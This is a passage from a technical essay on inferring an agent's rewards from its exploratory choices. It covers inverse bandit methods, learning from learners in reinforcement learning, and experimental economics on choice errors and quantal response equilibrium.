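The simplest model of learning by trial and error is the multi-armed bandit, whose name comes from slot machines. In each round the learner pulls one of several arms and receives a random reward. Each arm has a fixed average reward, which the learner doesn't know. The learner has to explore, which means trying arms that may turn out to be poor, and each pull of a poor arm has a cost. Regret is the total of these costs:

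regret = sum over arms of (gap × number of pulls)

An arm's gap is the difference between the best arm's average reward and its own. Pulling an arm with a gap of 0.5 for 300 rounds adds 150 to the regret. A no-regret learner is one whose average regret per round approaches zero as the number of rounds grows. Such a learner ends up pulling the best arm, or one equally good, almost all the time.

Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) introduced the inverse bandit problem in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*. An observer sees which arm a learner pulls in each round, but not the rewards, and tries to estimate each arm's average reward. The observer can easily rank the arms, because the learners studied in the paper pull better arms more often. But the observer can't infer the overall level of the rewards, because adding the same amount to every arm's reward would not change the learner's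 behaviour. Guo and colleagues therefore give the observer the best arm's average reward, and the observer estimates how far each other arm's average falls below it.

### Reading a gap from the last pull

Their solution uses the moment at which the learner gives up on an arm. One of the learners they study, successive elimination, pulls all its remaining arms in turn and keeps track of each arm's average reward. After n pulls of each arm, in a run of T rounds, it puts this margin of error around every average:

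C = √(2 ln T / n)

It permanently drops an arm once that arm's average is at least 2C below the highest average. Until then, the measured gap between the two averages is smaller than 2C, and when the arm is dropped, the gap has just reached 2C. An observer who knows the rule can count the pulls up to that point, calculate 2C and use it as an estimate of the gap.

In a run of 10,000 rounds, 2 ln T is 18.4. If the learner drops an arm after 300 pulls, C is √(18.4/300) = 0.248, so the arm is worse than the best one by about 0.50. Other counts give other gaps:

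| Pulls before the learner drops the arm | Estimated gap |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.86 |
| 300 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.27 |
| 3,000 | 0.16 |

Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, and 2C is greater than 1 until an arm's 74th pull, so the learner can't drop any arm before then.

The same method works in the Stay or Leave example if we treat each complete plan as an arm. Dividing the payoffs by 2 to fit the scale gives 1 for Staying, 0.5 for the plan with Left and 0 for the plan with Right. A learner that doesn't know these payoffs at first drops the plan with Right after 74 tries and the plan with Left after 295. From these counts the observer gets gaps of 1.00 and 0.50, or 2 and 1 in the original units. If the observer also knows that Staying has a payoff of 2 and that Leaving has no payoff of its own, it can work out that the payoffs at D are 0 for Right and 1 for Left. Once the learner has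 dropped both plans, it always Stays, and the observer learns no more from its behaviour than from the faultless agent's.

Another common learner, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), never drops an arm for good. In each round it adds the margin C, which is larger for arms with fewer pulls, to each arm's average and pulls the arm with the highest total. When it switches from a poor arm back to the best one, the two totals must be nearly equal, so the gap is about the difference between the two margins. If the poor arm has had 60 pulls at that point and the best arm 9,000, the margins are 0.554 and 0.045, and the gap is about 0.51.

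Both estimates require the observer to know the exact formula for C. Guo and colleagues point out that an observer who knows everything in the formula except the constant can still estimate all the gaps up to a common factor. It could then conclude that one arm's gap is twice another's, without knowing the size of either.

### How accurate the estimates can be

Guo and colleagues prove a limit that holds for every learner and every method of estimation. Take an arm that the learner pulls n times on average. The observer's expected error about that arm, in the worse of two bandits that are hard to tell apart, is at least

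1/16 × 1/√n

The learner has only n samples from the arm, so even an observer who saw every reward could not make their own error shrink faster than 1/√n. At 300 pulls the lower limit on the error is only 0.004, too small to matter in practice, but the rate matters because halving the error takes four times as many pulls. The two estimators above match this rate up to a factor that grows very slowly with n. Observers who see only the learner's choices can therefore do almost as well as if they had seen its rewards.

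However, an efficient learner soon pulls poor arms only rarely, and the number of times it pulls one grows only with the logarithm of T. Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026), in *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, note that the limit then falls only as 1/√(log T). To see four times as many pulls of a poor arm as in 10,000 rounds, the observer would need 10¹⁶ rounds, not 40,000. At one round per second, that would take more than 300 million years.

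An observer can learn more from a learner that explores more. Guo and colleagues allow for more exploration by replacing ln T in the margin with (T^α − 1)/α, where a larger α makes the learner more cautious about dropping an arm. With 10,000 rounds and α = 0.25, this raises the term from 9.2 to 36. The learner then pulls an arm with a gap of 0.5 about 1,150 times instead of 295, which roughly halves the observer's error and roughly quadruples the learner's regret.

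Their simulations agree with the theory. They ran UCB on two-armed bandits for up to 5,000 rounds at two levels of caution, and the observer's squared error was close to inversely proportional to the learner's regret. With four arms averaging 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, the worst arm was the hardest to estimate. The number of times an arm is pulled is inversely proportional to the square of its gap from the best arm, so an arm three times as far below the best gets about a ninth as many pulls, and the error in its estimate is roughly three times as large. The error stays about the same as a share of the gap, so an observer can tell that a very bad option is very bad, but has the least precise information about the options the agent is keenest to avoid.

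A test on battery charging shows where the method might be useful. Engineers often let a bandit algorithm choose which experiments to run, and someone who had only the list of experiments might want to know how well every option performed. Guo and colleagues took 20 charging protocols with average battery lifetimes between 573 and 1,208 cycles, ran UCB on them 250 times, and estimated the lifetimes from its choices alone. The error fell as the record of choices grew. In a smaller test with four protocols, they followed one that performed about equally well in two temperature ranges. The error was smaller in the range where that protocol was closer to the best. The lifetimes came from a mixture of laboratory data and physical simulation. The learner also used the same algorithm that the observer assumed, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with a human experimenter.

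### An explorer that reveals nothing

All of this works because the learner's exploration responds to the rewards it gets. Guo and colleagues also describe a learner, explore-then-commit, whose exploration doesn't. It pulls arms at random for about T^(2/3) of its T rounds (464 out of 10,000), then pulls the arm with the highest average for the rest of the run. It is a no-regret learner in every bandit. But the random pulls would be the same whatever the rewards were, so they carry no information about them, and the committed pulls show only which arm had the highest average.

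A fixed testing schedule can even produce the same record as successive elimination. Suppose a learner pulls each of two arms 300 times and then pulls arm A for the remaining 9,400 rounds. An observer can't tell from this record which method the learner used. If it used successive elimination, arm B is worse by about 0.50, but if it had decided beforehand to test each arm 300 times, B could be worse by almost any amount.

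Many separate runs of explore-then-commit would reveal a little more, because the learner sometimes commits to the wrong arm. Suppose each arm pays 0 or 1 about equally often. After 464 random pulls, the learner picks the worse arm in about 14% of runs when the gap is 0.05, and in under 2% when the gap is 0.1. Committing to the wrong arm is therefore a payoff-sensitive error. When the gap is 0.5, the learner almost never makes this error, so the size of a large gap remains hidden.

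### What follows from low regret alone

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who knows only that the learner's average regret falls to zero, not which learning algorithm it uses.

Such an observer can find a best action simply by predicting that the learner's most recent action is best. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the observer acts on these predictions, its total regret over the whole run is at most 1 higher than the learner's. Its average regret per round therefore also falls to zero.

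A learner's choices may not reveal the sizes of the rewards. Suppose there are four actions and the learner takes the first one in every round. It has no regret whether the rewards are (1, 0, 0, 0) or all 0.25. The first action's reward differs by 0.75 between the two cases, so any estimate of that reward is wrong by at least 0.375 in one of them, however many rounds the observer watches. Abdel Sadek and colleagues conclude that the best an observer can hope for here is "learning what the optimal action is".

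This learner would have done badly if another action had been best, so a stricter definition that required low regret under every possible reward would exclude it. Explore-then-commit meets the stricter definition, but its choices still don't reveal the gaps.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a learner that follows Boltzmann choice, which means it takes actions more often the more valuable it believes them to be. Its beliefs approach the truth as it learns. The table separates what they prove from what they conjecture.

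| What the observer wants | No-regret learner | Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| An action as good as the best | Possible (proved) | Possible (conjectured) |
| The choice probabilities that Boltzmann choice would give under the true reward | Impossible (proved) | Possible (conjectured) |
| The sizes of the rewards or action values | Impossible (proved) | Possible (proved) |

In the proof in the last row, the observer counts how often the learner has taken each action, treats these frequencies as Boltzmann choice probabilities, and takes logarithms to get the rewards. The observer needs to know β and the sum of all the rewards. Its error comes from estimating probabilities from a finite number of actions and from the learner's own mistaken beliefs. If the learner's total error over t rounds grows no faster than √t, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√t, provided the learner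 keeps a reasonable chance of taking every action. The bound is weaker when the learner rarely takes some action, and it applies only after the learner has tried them all.

The conjectured bounds contain no such penalty. When there is only one state, the proved result already implies a weaker guarantee about the best action. If the observer knows every reward to within 0.1, the action that looks best has a true reward at most 0.2 below the highest.

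In this model, the observer learns little from the learner's progress. With β fixed, the learner never stops making mistakes, so its average regret doesn't fall to zero unless all its actions are equally good. It eventually behaves like the Boltzmann agents that already know their rewards, and the observer learns from its continuing errors. The early rounds can even bias the observer's estimate. Suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0, β is 1, and the learner believes for the first 100 of 1,000 rounds that they give the same reward. It will take the better action in about 71% of all rounds instead of 73%, and the observer will estimate a reward gap of 0.89 instead of 1.

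Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with these impossibility results because the two make different assumptions about what the observer knows. Guo and colleagues assume a particular algorithm, with a rule that ties the number of pulls to the gap. The impossibility results assume only low regret, which many algorithms achieve, including some whose exploration is unrelated to the size of the rewards. Guo and colleagues themselves used explore-then-commit to show that no method could work for every low-regret learner.

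Neither guarantee for tasks with many states covers a state like D if the learner never visits it. For a no-regret learner, the guarantee concerns the total return from the start, and an observer who predicts Staying gets the full return whatever it believes about D. For a Boltzmann learner, the guarantee weights the error in each state by the square root of the share of time the learner has spent there. A state where the learner spends 1% of its time gets a weight of 0.1, and a state it never visits gets a weight of zero.

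### Knowing part of how the learner works

Petriconi and colleagues take a position between the two. Their observer knows that the learner belongs to a certain family but doesn't know the exact algorithm. The family contains close relatives of Thompson sampling, a method in which the learner picks each arm with the probability, given what it has seen, that this arm is the best. In their reference model, the probability of picking arm a is

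q(a) = v((μ(a) − κ) / σ(a))

Here μ(a) is the learner's current estimate of arm a's average reward, σ(a) is its uncertainty about that estimate, κ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one, and v is a fixed rising curve such as the cumulative normal distribution. The uncertainty depends on how often the learner has pulled each arm but not on the rewards it received. An observer who knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how noisy the rewards are can therefore calculate σ and solve for the gap between any two estimates.

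When a learner's belief about the value of each of two arms is a normal curve with an uncertainty of 0.1, picking the better-looking arm 84% of the time means it believes the gap between their values is 0.20. The believed gap is 0.62 if it picks that arm 99.9% of the time, and 0.74 if it does so 99.99% of the time. An observer would need thousands of choices at the same stage of learning to tell the last two cases apart. The calculation becomes unstable as the learner settles on one arm, so Petriconi and colleagues apply it only to rounds in which the learner still has a substantial chance of picking either arm. Those rounds make up a smaller and smaller share of the record.

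A single choice also doesn't reveal how likely the learner was to make it. In one of their experiments, the learner updates its beliefs only after each batch of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 rounds, so the observer can estimate its choice probabilities by counting how often it picks each arm within a batch. Larger batches make these estimates more accurate but give the learner fewer chances to update.

This method recovers what the learner believes about the arms' rewards, which may differ from the true rewards. A learner that had bad luck with an arm will underrate it, and so will the observer. The learner's beliefs are good enough for predicting what it will do next, but a helper who wanted to know which option would serve the learner better would need more evidence.

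Auction researchers can infer more while knowing less about the learning algorithm, because they know more about the payoffs. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) infer how much advertisers value what they bid for, assuming only that the bidders are no-regret learners. Earlier economists had assumed that bidders were in a Nash equilibrium. As *Response Prediction for Low-Regret Agents* (2019) notes, each bidder in this model has a single unknown parameter. The auction rules determine everything else, including what a different bid would have won and cost.

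Suppose a bidder could have paid 6 for 2 clicks, 30 for 5 clicks or 90 for 8 clicks by always making a low, middle or high bid. If it settles on the middle bid and each click is worth v, then 5v − 30 must be at least as large as 2v − 6 and 8v − 90, so v is between 8 and 20. The range narrows with more possible bids. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) applied a version of this method to 120 bidders, choosing for each the whole number from 1 to 60 that made the bidder's regret smallest. The method gave a single answer for all but one bidder, whose value could have been anywhere from 49 to 52. A single answer may be wrong, but these results show that there is much less ambiguity when one number determines every payoff. The general impossibility result instead allows the rewards for different actions to be unrelated, as they are at D.

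### Successive policies

In a task with several states, a learner changes its whole policy as it improves. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, infer the reward from two successive policies. They assume that the learner makes soft policy improvements: it works out the value of each action given how it currently behaves, including a bonus for randomness, and then switches to Boltzmann choice based on those values. If π₁ is the policy before the change and π₂ the policy after it, a reward that explains the change is

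r(s, a) = (1/β) × [log π₂(a in s) + γ × (expected divergence at the next state)]

The divergence at a state is the average of log(π₁/π₂) over the actions that π₁ would take there. The observer needs to know β, where each action leads and the discount factor.

Suppose the agent in the Stay or Leave example begins by choosing at random everywhere, with β = 1 and γ = 1. After one improvement it Leaves in 31% of runs and goes Left on 73% of its visits to D. The formula gives:

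| Choice | log π₂ | Divergence at the next state | Recovered reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | −0.369 | 0 | −0.369 | 2 |
| Leave | −1.176 | 0.120 | −1.056 | 0 |
| Left at D | −0.313 | 0 | −0.313 | 1 |
| Right at D | −1.313 | 0 | −1.313 | 0 |

The gap at D is 1, which is correct, and the recovered rewards differ from the true ones only by potential shaping. The observer would have learned just as much from a finished Boltzmann agent. Watching more improvements doesn't remove the shaping, because shaping leaves every soft improvement unchanged, as Jacq and colleagues prove.

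A beginner visits D more often than a finished agent, but the extra visits can reveal little about the payoffs. With β = 5, a finished agent visits D in 0.7% of runs, while a beginner that chooses at random visits it in half of them. The beginner's moves at D are also random, so they provide no information about the payoffs. After one full improvement, its moves at D are informative, but it goes there only about once in 900 runs.

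A learner that changes in small steps keeps visiting D while its behaviour there improves. Ramponi and colleagues study learners of this kind, which adjust their policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected return fastest. Suppose again that the agent starts by choosing at random, and that its learning rate, which sets the size of its steps, is 1. One step raises its probability of going Left from 50% to 56% if the gap at D is 1, and to 62% if the gap is 2. So how quickly the agent's behaviour changes reveals the gap, even if it will eventually go Left every time.

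Their method, LOGEL, estimates the reward as the weighted sum of known features that best predicts the learner's steps. It can find the weights only if each feature affects those steps in a distinct way. As with finished agents, the weight of a feature that occurs only at D is hard to estimate if visits there are rare. If the learner in the example reached D in 1% of runs instead of half, the same step would raise its probability of going Left only to 50.1%. Without knowing the learning rate, the observer can recover the weights only up to a common factor, because a learner with half the reward and twice the learning rate would take the same steps.

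### Experiments with successive policies

Jacq and colleagues first tested their formula on a small grid, giving the observer two exact policies. The learner scored −19.7 before its improvement and 0.72 after. An agent trained on the recovered reward scored 5.68, the highest possible score. The researchers then replaced the exact policies with samples of 1,000 moves after each update, and used learners that didn't all follow the assumed method. The observer also assumed the wrong amount of randomness.

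| How the learner improved | Updates observed | Learner's best score | Observer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft policy improvement | 3 | 4.18 | 4.68 |
| Soft value iteration | 20 | 3.59 | 4.73 |
| Q-learning | 50 | 3.99 | 3.65 |
| Random steps towards the best policy | 10 | 1.76 | 3.95 |

Jacq and colleagues also tried simulated robots. On a scale where the learner's first observed policy scores 0 and its last scores 1, agents trained on the recovered reward scored 1.54 on Reacher, 1.40 on HalfCheetah and 1.53 on Ant, but −0.99 on Hopper, a one-legged robot. They suggest, but did not test, that Hopper fell over so often early in training that the observer inferred that lying on the ground was rewarding.

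Ramponi and colleagues compared LOGEL with the method of Jacq and colleagues on another grid. LOGEL recovered the reward weights from four kinds of learner, including three that did not follow the gradient. The other method failed with the gradient learner and needed more updates than LOGEL for two of the others. LOGEL also found a useful reward for Hopper, but it had to weigh only two features, the distance the robot had moved and the size of its actions, while the other method had to learn a reward with a neural network. Some of LOGEL's advantage may therefore come from the choice of features.

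Learners can also affect one another. *Multiagent Learning from Learners* extends the method of Jacq and colleagues to games in which several agents learn at once, and recovers their rewards without assuming they have reached an equilibrium.

### Searching that looks like a preference

An observer who ignores an agent's exploration can get its preferences wrong. Burke, Lu and colleagues (2020) found this in *Learning rewards for robotic ultrasound scanning using probabilistic temporal ranking*, when they tried to teach a robot to take ultrasound images. A person guided the robot's arm through ten scans, each time searching a soft container of gel for a lump of putty that stood in for a tumour. Most of each scan was searching, so the recordings contained many poor images.

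The usual method, maximum-entropy IRL, assumes that the probability of a whole demonstration is proportional to the exponential of its total reward, so it tends to assign high reward to the kinds of images that appear often. Burke and colleagues instead assumed that later images in a scan are usually better than earlier ones. They drew pairs of images from the same scan, ranked the later one higher, and fitted a reward to these rankings with the formula that T-REX uses to compare whole demonstrations. The formula treats the later image as only probably better, which allows for scans that get worse for a while before they improve.

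They compared the methods in a simple grid world, where an agent had to reach a hidden target, and then on the real robot. In the grid world, the observer saw five demonstrations in each of 100 layouts.

| Test | Maximum-entropy IRL | Ranking by time |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, agent goes straight to the target (average return) | 9.58 | 9.51 |
| Grid world, agent has to search first (average return) | 3.31 | 7.42 |
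| Robot, 15 scans per method (average image rating) | 0.119 | 0.254 |

In the robot experiment, exploration was only one of the problems for maximum-entropy IRL. Burke and colleagues point out that it also had much less data, because it treated each of the ten scans as one data point, while their own ranking method had 50,000 pairs of images. The grid world gives clearer evidence. With the same number of demonstrations, maximum-entropy IRL did as well as the ranking method when the agent knew where to go, and much worse when the agent had to search.

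T-REX can also rank demonstrations by the order in which a learner produced them. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations* reports that it can infer a goal from the learner's unsteady improvement at a task.

The order in which an agent tries options is weak evidence of how it ranks the ones it abandons. Suppose an agent goes Left at D in its early runs, tries Right in a few later ones, and then Stays for good. Ranking later choices above earlier ones correctly puts Staying first, but it also puts Right above Left just because the agent happened to try Right later.

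## Do people's mistakes behave as these models assume?

To infer payoffs from an agent's choices, an observer has to assume a rule for how the agent errs or explores. That rule is hard to check without knowing the payoffs, but experimenters can check it because they set the payoffs themselves and count how often people choose the worse option. Much of the evidence comes from choices between lotteries and from simple games.

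### Choices between lotteries

In a typical question, a person chooses between €30 for certain and an 80% chance of €40. Neither answer is a mistake in itself, since a cautious person may prefer the sure money. Economists therefore need a theory of preferences as well as a theory of errors to identify mistakes. The standard theory of preferences is expected utility, in which a person attaches a utility to each sum of money and picks the gamble with the higher average utility. Many experiments had found answers that contradict it, and in 1994 two papers in the same issue of *Econometrica* allowed that some of these answers might be errors.

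Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used the simplest error rule, a fixed chance of giving the unintended answer to any question. Earlier tests had usually counted the answers that agreed with a theory and ignored any pattern in the rest. With a fixed error rate, a theory also predicts the pattern in the rest. Suppose expected utility implies that anyone who prefers the safer gamble in one question also prefers it in another, and that people give the wrong answer to each question 10% of the time, independently. Then, of the people who prefer the safer gamble in both questions, 9% should choose it only in the first and another 9% only in the second.

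| Answers to the two questions | Someone who prefers the safer gambles | Someone who prefers the riskier gambles |
|---|---|---|
| Safe, safe | 81% | 1% |
| Safe, risky | 9% | 9% |
| Risky, safe | 9% | 9% |
| Risky, risky | 1% | 81% |

If fixed errors are the whole explanation, the two contradictory patterns should be equally common, whatever the mix of people. If one is much more common than the other, a different theory of preferences may fit better.

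Camerer and Harless applied this method to 23 data sets with several thousand choices. They found no single best theory, but a short list of theories, from simple to complex, that fit best for their complexity. Expected utility was on the list. Expected utility did better when the two gambles in a question had the same possible prizes, and badly when they didn't.

Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, made errors depend on the stakes. In their model, a person compares the values of two gambles, but a random amount drawn from a bell curve disturbs the comparison. They asked 80 people 200 questions each and fitted 11 theories of preference to each person separately. Fitting each person separately isn't always feasible because it takes so many answers per person, as Harrison and Rutström (2009) point out in *Expected Utility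 Theory and Prospect Theory*. They instead fitted two theories to the whole sample at once and estimated each theory's weight from the data.

The error rule can change what an economist concludes about preferences. Suppose everyone follows expected utility, and 80% of people prefer the safer gamble in each of two questions. The first question is a close call, so people get it wrong 30% of the time, but they get the second wrong only 5% of the time. About 23.5% of people will then answer "risky, safe" and only 8.5% will answer "safe, risky". An economist who assumed the same error rate for both questions would wrongly reject expected utility. Loomes and Pogrebna (2014) warn that the estimates and conclusions of such tests may vary considerably with how researchers model the random part of choice.

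*Investigation to Stochastic Preference Theory Using Experimental Data* compares three error rules: the fixed error rate, the noisy comparison of values, and stochastic preference. Under stochastic preference, a person's taste for risk varies from one question to the next, and each answer is the best one for their taste at that moment. The fixed error rate did not fit particularly well, and the other two fit considerably better.

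Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002), in *A Microeconometric Test of Alternative Stochastic Theories of Risky Choice*, tried combinations of these rules on two samples of 46 people, who each answered 90 questions. The best-fitting model combined varying tastes with a tremble. Varying tastes alone cannot explain why someone picks a gamble that pays less whatever happens, since no attitude to risk favours it, but a tremble can. Trembles became less frequent as people gained experience, so an observer who measured their rate in the early rounds would overestimate it for later ones.

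These results favour payoff-sensitive errors over payoff-independent trembles, but suggest people may make both kinds. This matters most for very bad options. If an agent goes Right at D by accident 1% of the time, that share won't fall however bad Right is, and the value gap inferred from the Boltzmann formula with β = 1 will never exceed 4.6.

### From lotteries to games

Economists also began with fixed error rates when they studied mistakes in games. Goeree and colleagues mention a 1992 study by McKelvey and Palfrey in which errors were unrelated to payoffs. It looked at the centipede game, in which two players take turns to end the game or pass. Harless and Camerer (1995), in *An error rate analysis of experimental data testing Nash refinements*, applied their lottery method to the refinements that Selten's work had inspired. They argue that counting correct predictions isn't enough,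 because some wrong predictions are more damaging to a refinement than others. For example, if a refinement predicts one move for each of two players, an outcome requires one error if one player departs from the prediction and two if both do.

In McKelvey and Palfrey's later model, quantal response equilibrium, errors depend on the stakes. The model matched laboratory behaviour well in auctions, bargaining and many other games. In 2004 Camerer, Ho and Chong wrote that it "almost always explains the direction of deviations from Nash" and should replace Nash equilibrium as the standard benchmark.

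### A model that can fit anything

Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, asked how much this success proves. They prove that for any finite game in which the players choose at the same time, and any behaviour that gives every action some positive probability, there are payoff shocks, averaging zero for every action, that make this behaviour a quantal response equilibrium. The theorem still holds if the shocks have to be independent of one another, or if every action's shock has to follow the same distribution. The model begins to exclude some behaviour only when researchers impose both conditions.

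The proof treats each player separately. The other players' observed behaviour determines how much each of the player's actions is worth on average. The remaining step is to find shocks that turn those values into the player's observed choice frequencies.

D provides an example. Left pays 1 and Right pays 0. The shock to Left is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10. The shock to Right is 2 higher, except that totals above 10 wrap round to the bottom of the range, so a Left shock of 9 gives a Right shock of −9. Each shock on its own is therefore uniform between −10 and 10. But on 90% of visits the shock to Right is 2 higher than the shock to Left, which outweighs the payoff difference of 1, so the agent goes Right. With a range of −100 to 100, it would go Right on 99% of visits.

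A good fit in a single game is therefore evidence for the model only if researchers restricted the shocks in advance, however many times people play the game. Most applications restrict them by assuming the logit formula. In a game with three actions, two numbers describe a player's behaviour, and the logit model generally allows only pairs that lie on certain curves. In a symmetric game with two actions, it may exclude very little. Haile and colleagues suggest simulating the range of behaviour that a model allows before deciding how impressive its fit is. They regard their theorem as an objection to testing quantal response equilibrium by fit alone, not to the model itself.

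The theorem is a bigger problem for an observer who is trying to infer the payoffs. Haile and colleagues contrast it with a 1994 result by Steven Berry, who held the distribution of the shocks fixed and let the payoffs vary. Berry proved that for any choice frequencies, exactly one set of average payoffs then fits, once we fix their overall level. So an observer who assumes the logit formula will always get an answer for the gap at D. If the agent goes Right 90% of the time, the formula with β = 1 gives a gap of 2.2 in favour of Right. The shocks could be the wrapped ones and the agent could prefer Left, but the observer would see no sign of this, because choice frequencies from one state can't test the rule used to interpret them.

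### Restricting how choices respond to payoffs

Goeree and colleagues accept the theorem but consider such contrived shocks unreasonable. Their regular quantal response equilibrium requires players to choose better actions more often than worse ones. This excludes the agent with the wrapped shocks, which goes Right on 90% of its visits although Left is better.

Weaker conditions don't exclude the agent with wrapped shocks. Goeree and colleagues show that in any model with added shocks, adding the same amount to every action's payoff leaves behaviour unchanged, and raising one action's payoff never makes another action more common. The agent with wrapped shocks meets both conditions. It goes Right on 90% of visits when the gap is below 2, and always goes Left when the gap is above 2.

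Goeree and colleagues also found that the right order is guaranteed if the shocks are exchangeable, which means that swapping them between actions would not change their joint distribution. Independent shocks with identical distributions meet this condition, and so do some correlated ones. The wrapped shocks don't, because the shock to Right is usually the higher of the two. Experiments can test whether people's errors meet this condition.

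### Tests that compare several games

Haile and colleagues recommend comparing behaviour across related games, on the assumption that the distribution of the shocks stays the same while the payoffs change. When there are only two actions, making one of them more attractive should then never make people choose it less. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned a more general version of this idea into a statistical test. For two games with any number of actions, it requires that

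sum over actions of (change in average payoff × change in choice probability) ≥ 0

A similar condition applies to longer cycles of games. The test doesn't depend on the logit formula or on any other particular distribution.

In their experiment, 96 students at the University of California, Irvine played up to four card games against randomly chosen opponents. In each game, both players picked one of three cards, which we can call 1, 2 and Joker. Only the row player's payoffs changed between games. The fourth game differed from the first only in that the row player got 20 instead of 10 when both players picked card 1. The table gives the row players' choices in these two games and each card's average payoff given what the column players chose.

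| Row player's card | Average payoff, first game | Share of choices, first game | Average payoff, fourth game | Share of choices, fourth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 27% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 16.5 | 35% | 19.7 | 22% |
| Joker | 17.3 | 38% | 17.3 | 31% |

In the fourth game, card 2 became the best card for the row players, but they chose it least. Its average payoff rose about twice as much as card 1's, yet its share of choices fell by 13 percentage points while card 1's rose by 20. The sum in the condition is about −0.09, so these averages violate it. The row players seem to have chosen card 1 because its payoff was visibly higher. That higher payoff gave the column players more reason to avoid the card that lost to card 1, and they mostly did, which made card 2 a better choice than card 1. The column players' choices followed the order of their payoffs, with 49% for the best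 card, 37% for the second best and 15% for the worst.

Melo and colleagues rejected quantal response equilibrium when they pooled everyone's choices. The test statistic was 68, well above the rejection threshold of 30, and all of the evidence against the model came from the row players. When they tested each of the 96 students separately, they could reject the model for only 29 at the 5% level.

One explanation is that people differ. Russell Golman proved in 2011 that a group whose members each follow a quantal response rule may not behave as a whole like any single person who follows one. An observer who combines recordings from several demonstrators could run into the same problem. The individual results are also weaker evidence than they seem, because each student made only about 40 choices, while the smallest data set that Melo and colleagues used in simulations to check the test had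 1,000. On average, a student's choices violated 42% of the inequalities, but with so few choices the test often couldn't rule out chance. Melo and colleagues note that passing the test shows only that some quantal response model could explain the behaviour.

### Estimating the errors themselves

Hoelzemann, Webb and Xie (2024), in *Non-Parametric Identification and Testing of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected much more data per person and estimated the distribution of the errors instead of assuming it. They also estimated how much people valued each sum of money, whereas Melo and colleagues had treated utility as equal to money in their main analysis.

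At the University of Vienna, 100 people each played 200 rounds of matching pennies. Two of the payoffs, one for each player, varied from round to round between 10 and 48, and the other payoffs stayed the same. This gave 400 different combinations.

In this method, raising player 2's payoff changes how player 2 behaves, which changes how much each action is worth to player 1 even though player 1's own payoffs stay the same. If the distribution of errors doesn't change between games, player 1 should be equally likely to pick an action whenever it has the same advantage in utility, whatever combination of payoffs produced that advantage. Hoelzemann and colleagues prove that enough variation in payoffs identifies the error distribution and the utility of money, with information left over. They used this extra information to test the model by checking whether choices in about half of the data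 fitted the same error distribution as choices in the rest.

How many people failed the test depended heavily on what the researchers assumed.

| Assumptions about each person | Share of people who failed the test |
|---|---|
| Utility equals money, and errors follow the logit formula | 70% |
| Only one of these two assumptions | About 50% |
| Neither assumption | 30% |

Many people in the first row failed because of the formula, not because they responded to payoffs in the wrong way. Each person made only 200 choices, and simulations showed that the test fails slightly too many people in samples of that size, so the true share in the last row may be lower. For the group as a whole, Hoelzemann and colleagues rejected quantal response equilibrium under every set of assumptions, but with 10,000 choices for each player's role, the test can detect even small departures. The versions with a flexible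 error distribution still achieved more than 90% of the largest possible improvement over random guessing.

The estimated errors were more often small or very large, and less often medium-sized, than the logit formula assumes. If very large errors are more common than the formula assumes, an action that an agent takes once in a thousand visits may be much worse than the formula suggests.

People also overvalued whichever action appeared at the top of the screen, by about €3, or 6% of the highest possible payoff. Such errors favour one action over another, so they break the condition that lets an observer infer a ranking from choice frequencies. If Left is always at the top and Right is worth €2 more, people with this bias will choose Left more often, and a longer record will make the wrong ranking look more certain. An experimenter can avoid this by randomizing the order of the options. An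 observer of everyday behaviour usually can't, and may not know which option comes to mind first.

### Exploring on purpose

In all of these experiments, people knew the payoffs. When people don't know the payoffs, they may choose an option that looks worse because they want to learn more about it. Psychologists call this directed exploration, and distinguish it from random exploration, in which people choose the best-looking option less consistently.

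The two are hard to separate in ordinary behaviour because people learn most about the options they like, so an unfamiliar option is usually one that looked bad early on. Wilson, Geana and colleagues (2014), in *Humans Use Directed and Random Exploration to Solve the Explore–Exploit Dilemma*, solved this problem by dictating the first four choices in each game. Players had two options that gave varying numbers of points. In some games they had to try each option twice, and in others they had to try one three times and the other once. They then had either one free choice or six.

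Exploring can help someone with six choices left, but not someone with only one, who has no later choice in which to use the information. The researchers therefore compared the first free choice in games with one free choice and games with six. The table uses made-up numbers to show how each kind of exploration would affect that choice. In this example, the less familiar option looks 5 points worse, and the player normally follows Boltzmann choice with β = 0.2 per point. Random exploration halves β, and directed exploration adds a bonus of 8 points to the less familiar option.

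| Situation | Log odds of the less familiar option | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One choice left | 0.2 × (−5) = −1 | 27% |
| Six choices left, random exploration | 0.1 × (−5) = −0.5 | 38% |
| Six choices left, directed exploration | 0.2 × (−5 + 8) = 0.6 | 65% |

Wilson and colleagues found both effects. When people had more choices ahead of them, they picked the less familiar option more often, and their choices depended less on which option had paid better.

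Random exploration makes choices noisier, but the player still picks the option that looks better more than half the time, so an observer can infer the ranking. An observer who knows that β has fallen can also infer the size of the gap between the options. Directed exploration can reverse the ranking the observer infers. If the player chose the less familiar option 65% of the time, an observer who didn't account for the bonus would conclude that the player thought it 3 points better, when the player actually thought it 5 points worse.

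Gershman (2018), in *Deconstructing the Human Algorithms for Exploration*, connected the two kinds of exploration to the learning algorithms UCB and Thompson sampling. UCB favours the option with the larger margin of uncertainty, so its choices depend on the difference in uncertainty between the options. Under Thompson sampling, choices become more random as the total uncertainty grows. Gershman's model includes both:

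P(option 1) = Φ(w₁ × V + w₂ × RU + w₃ × V/TU)

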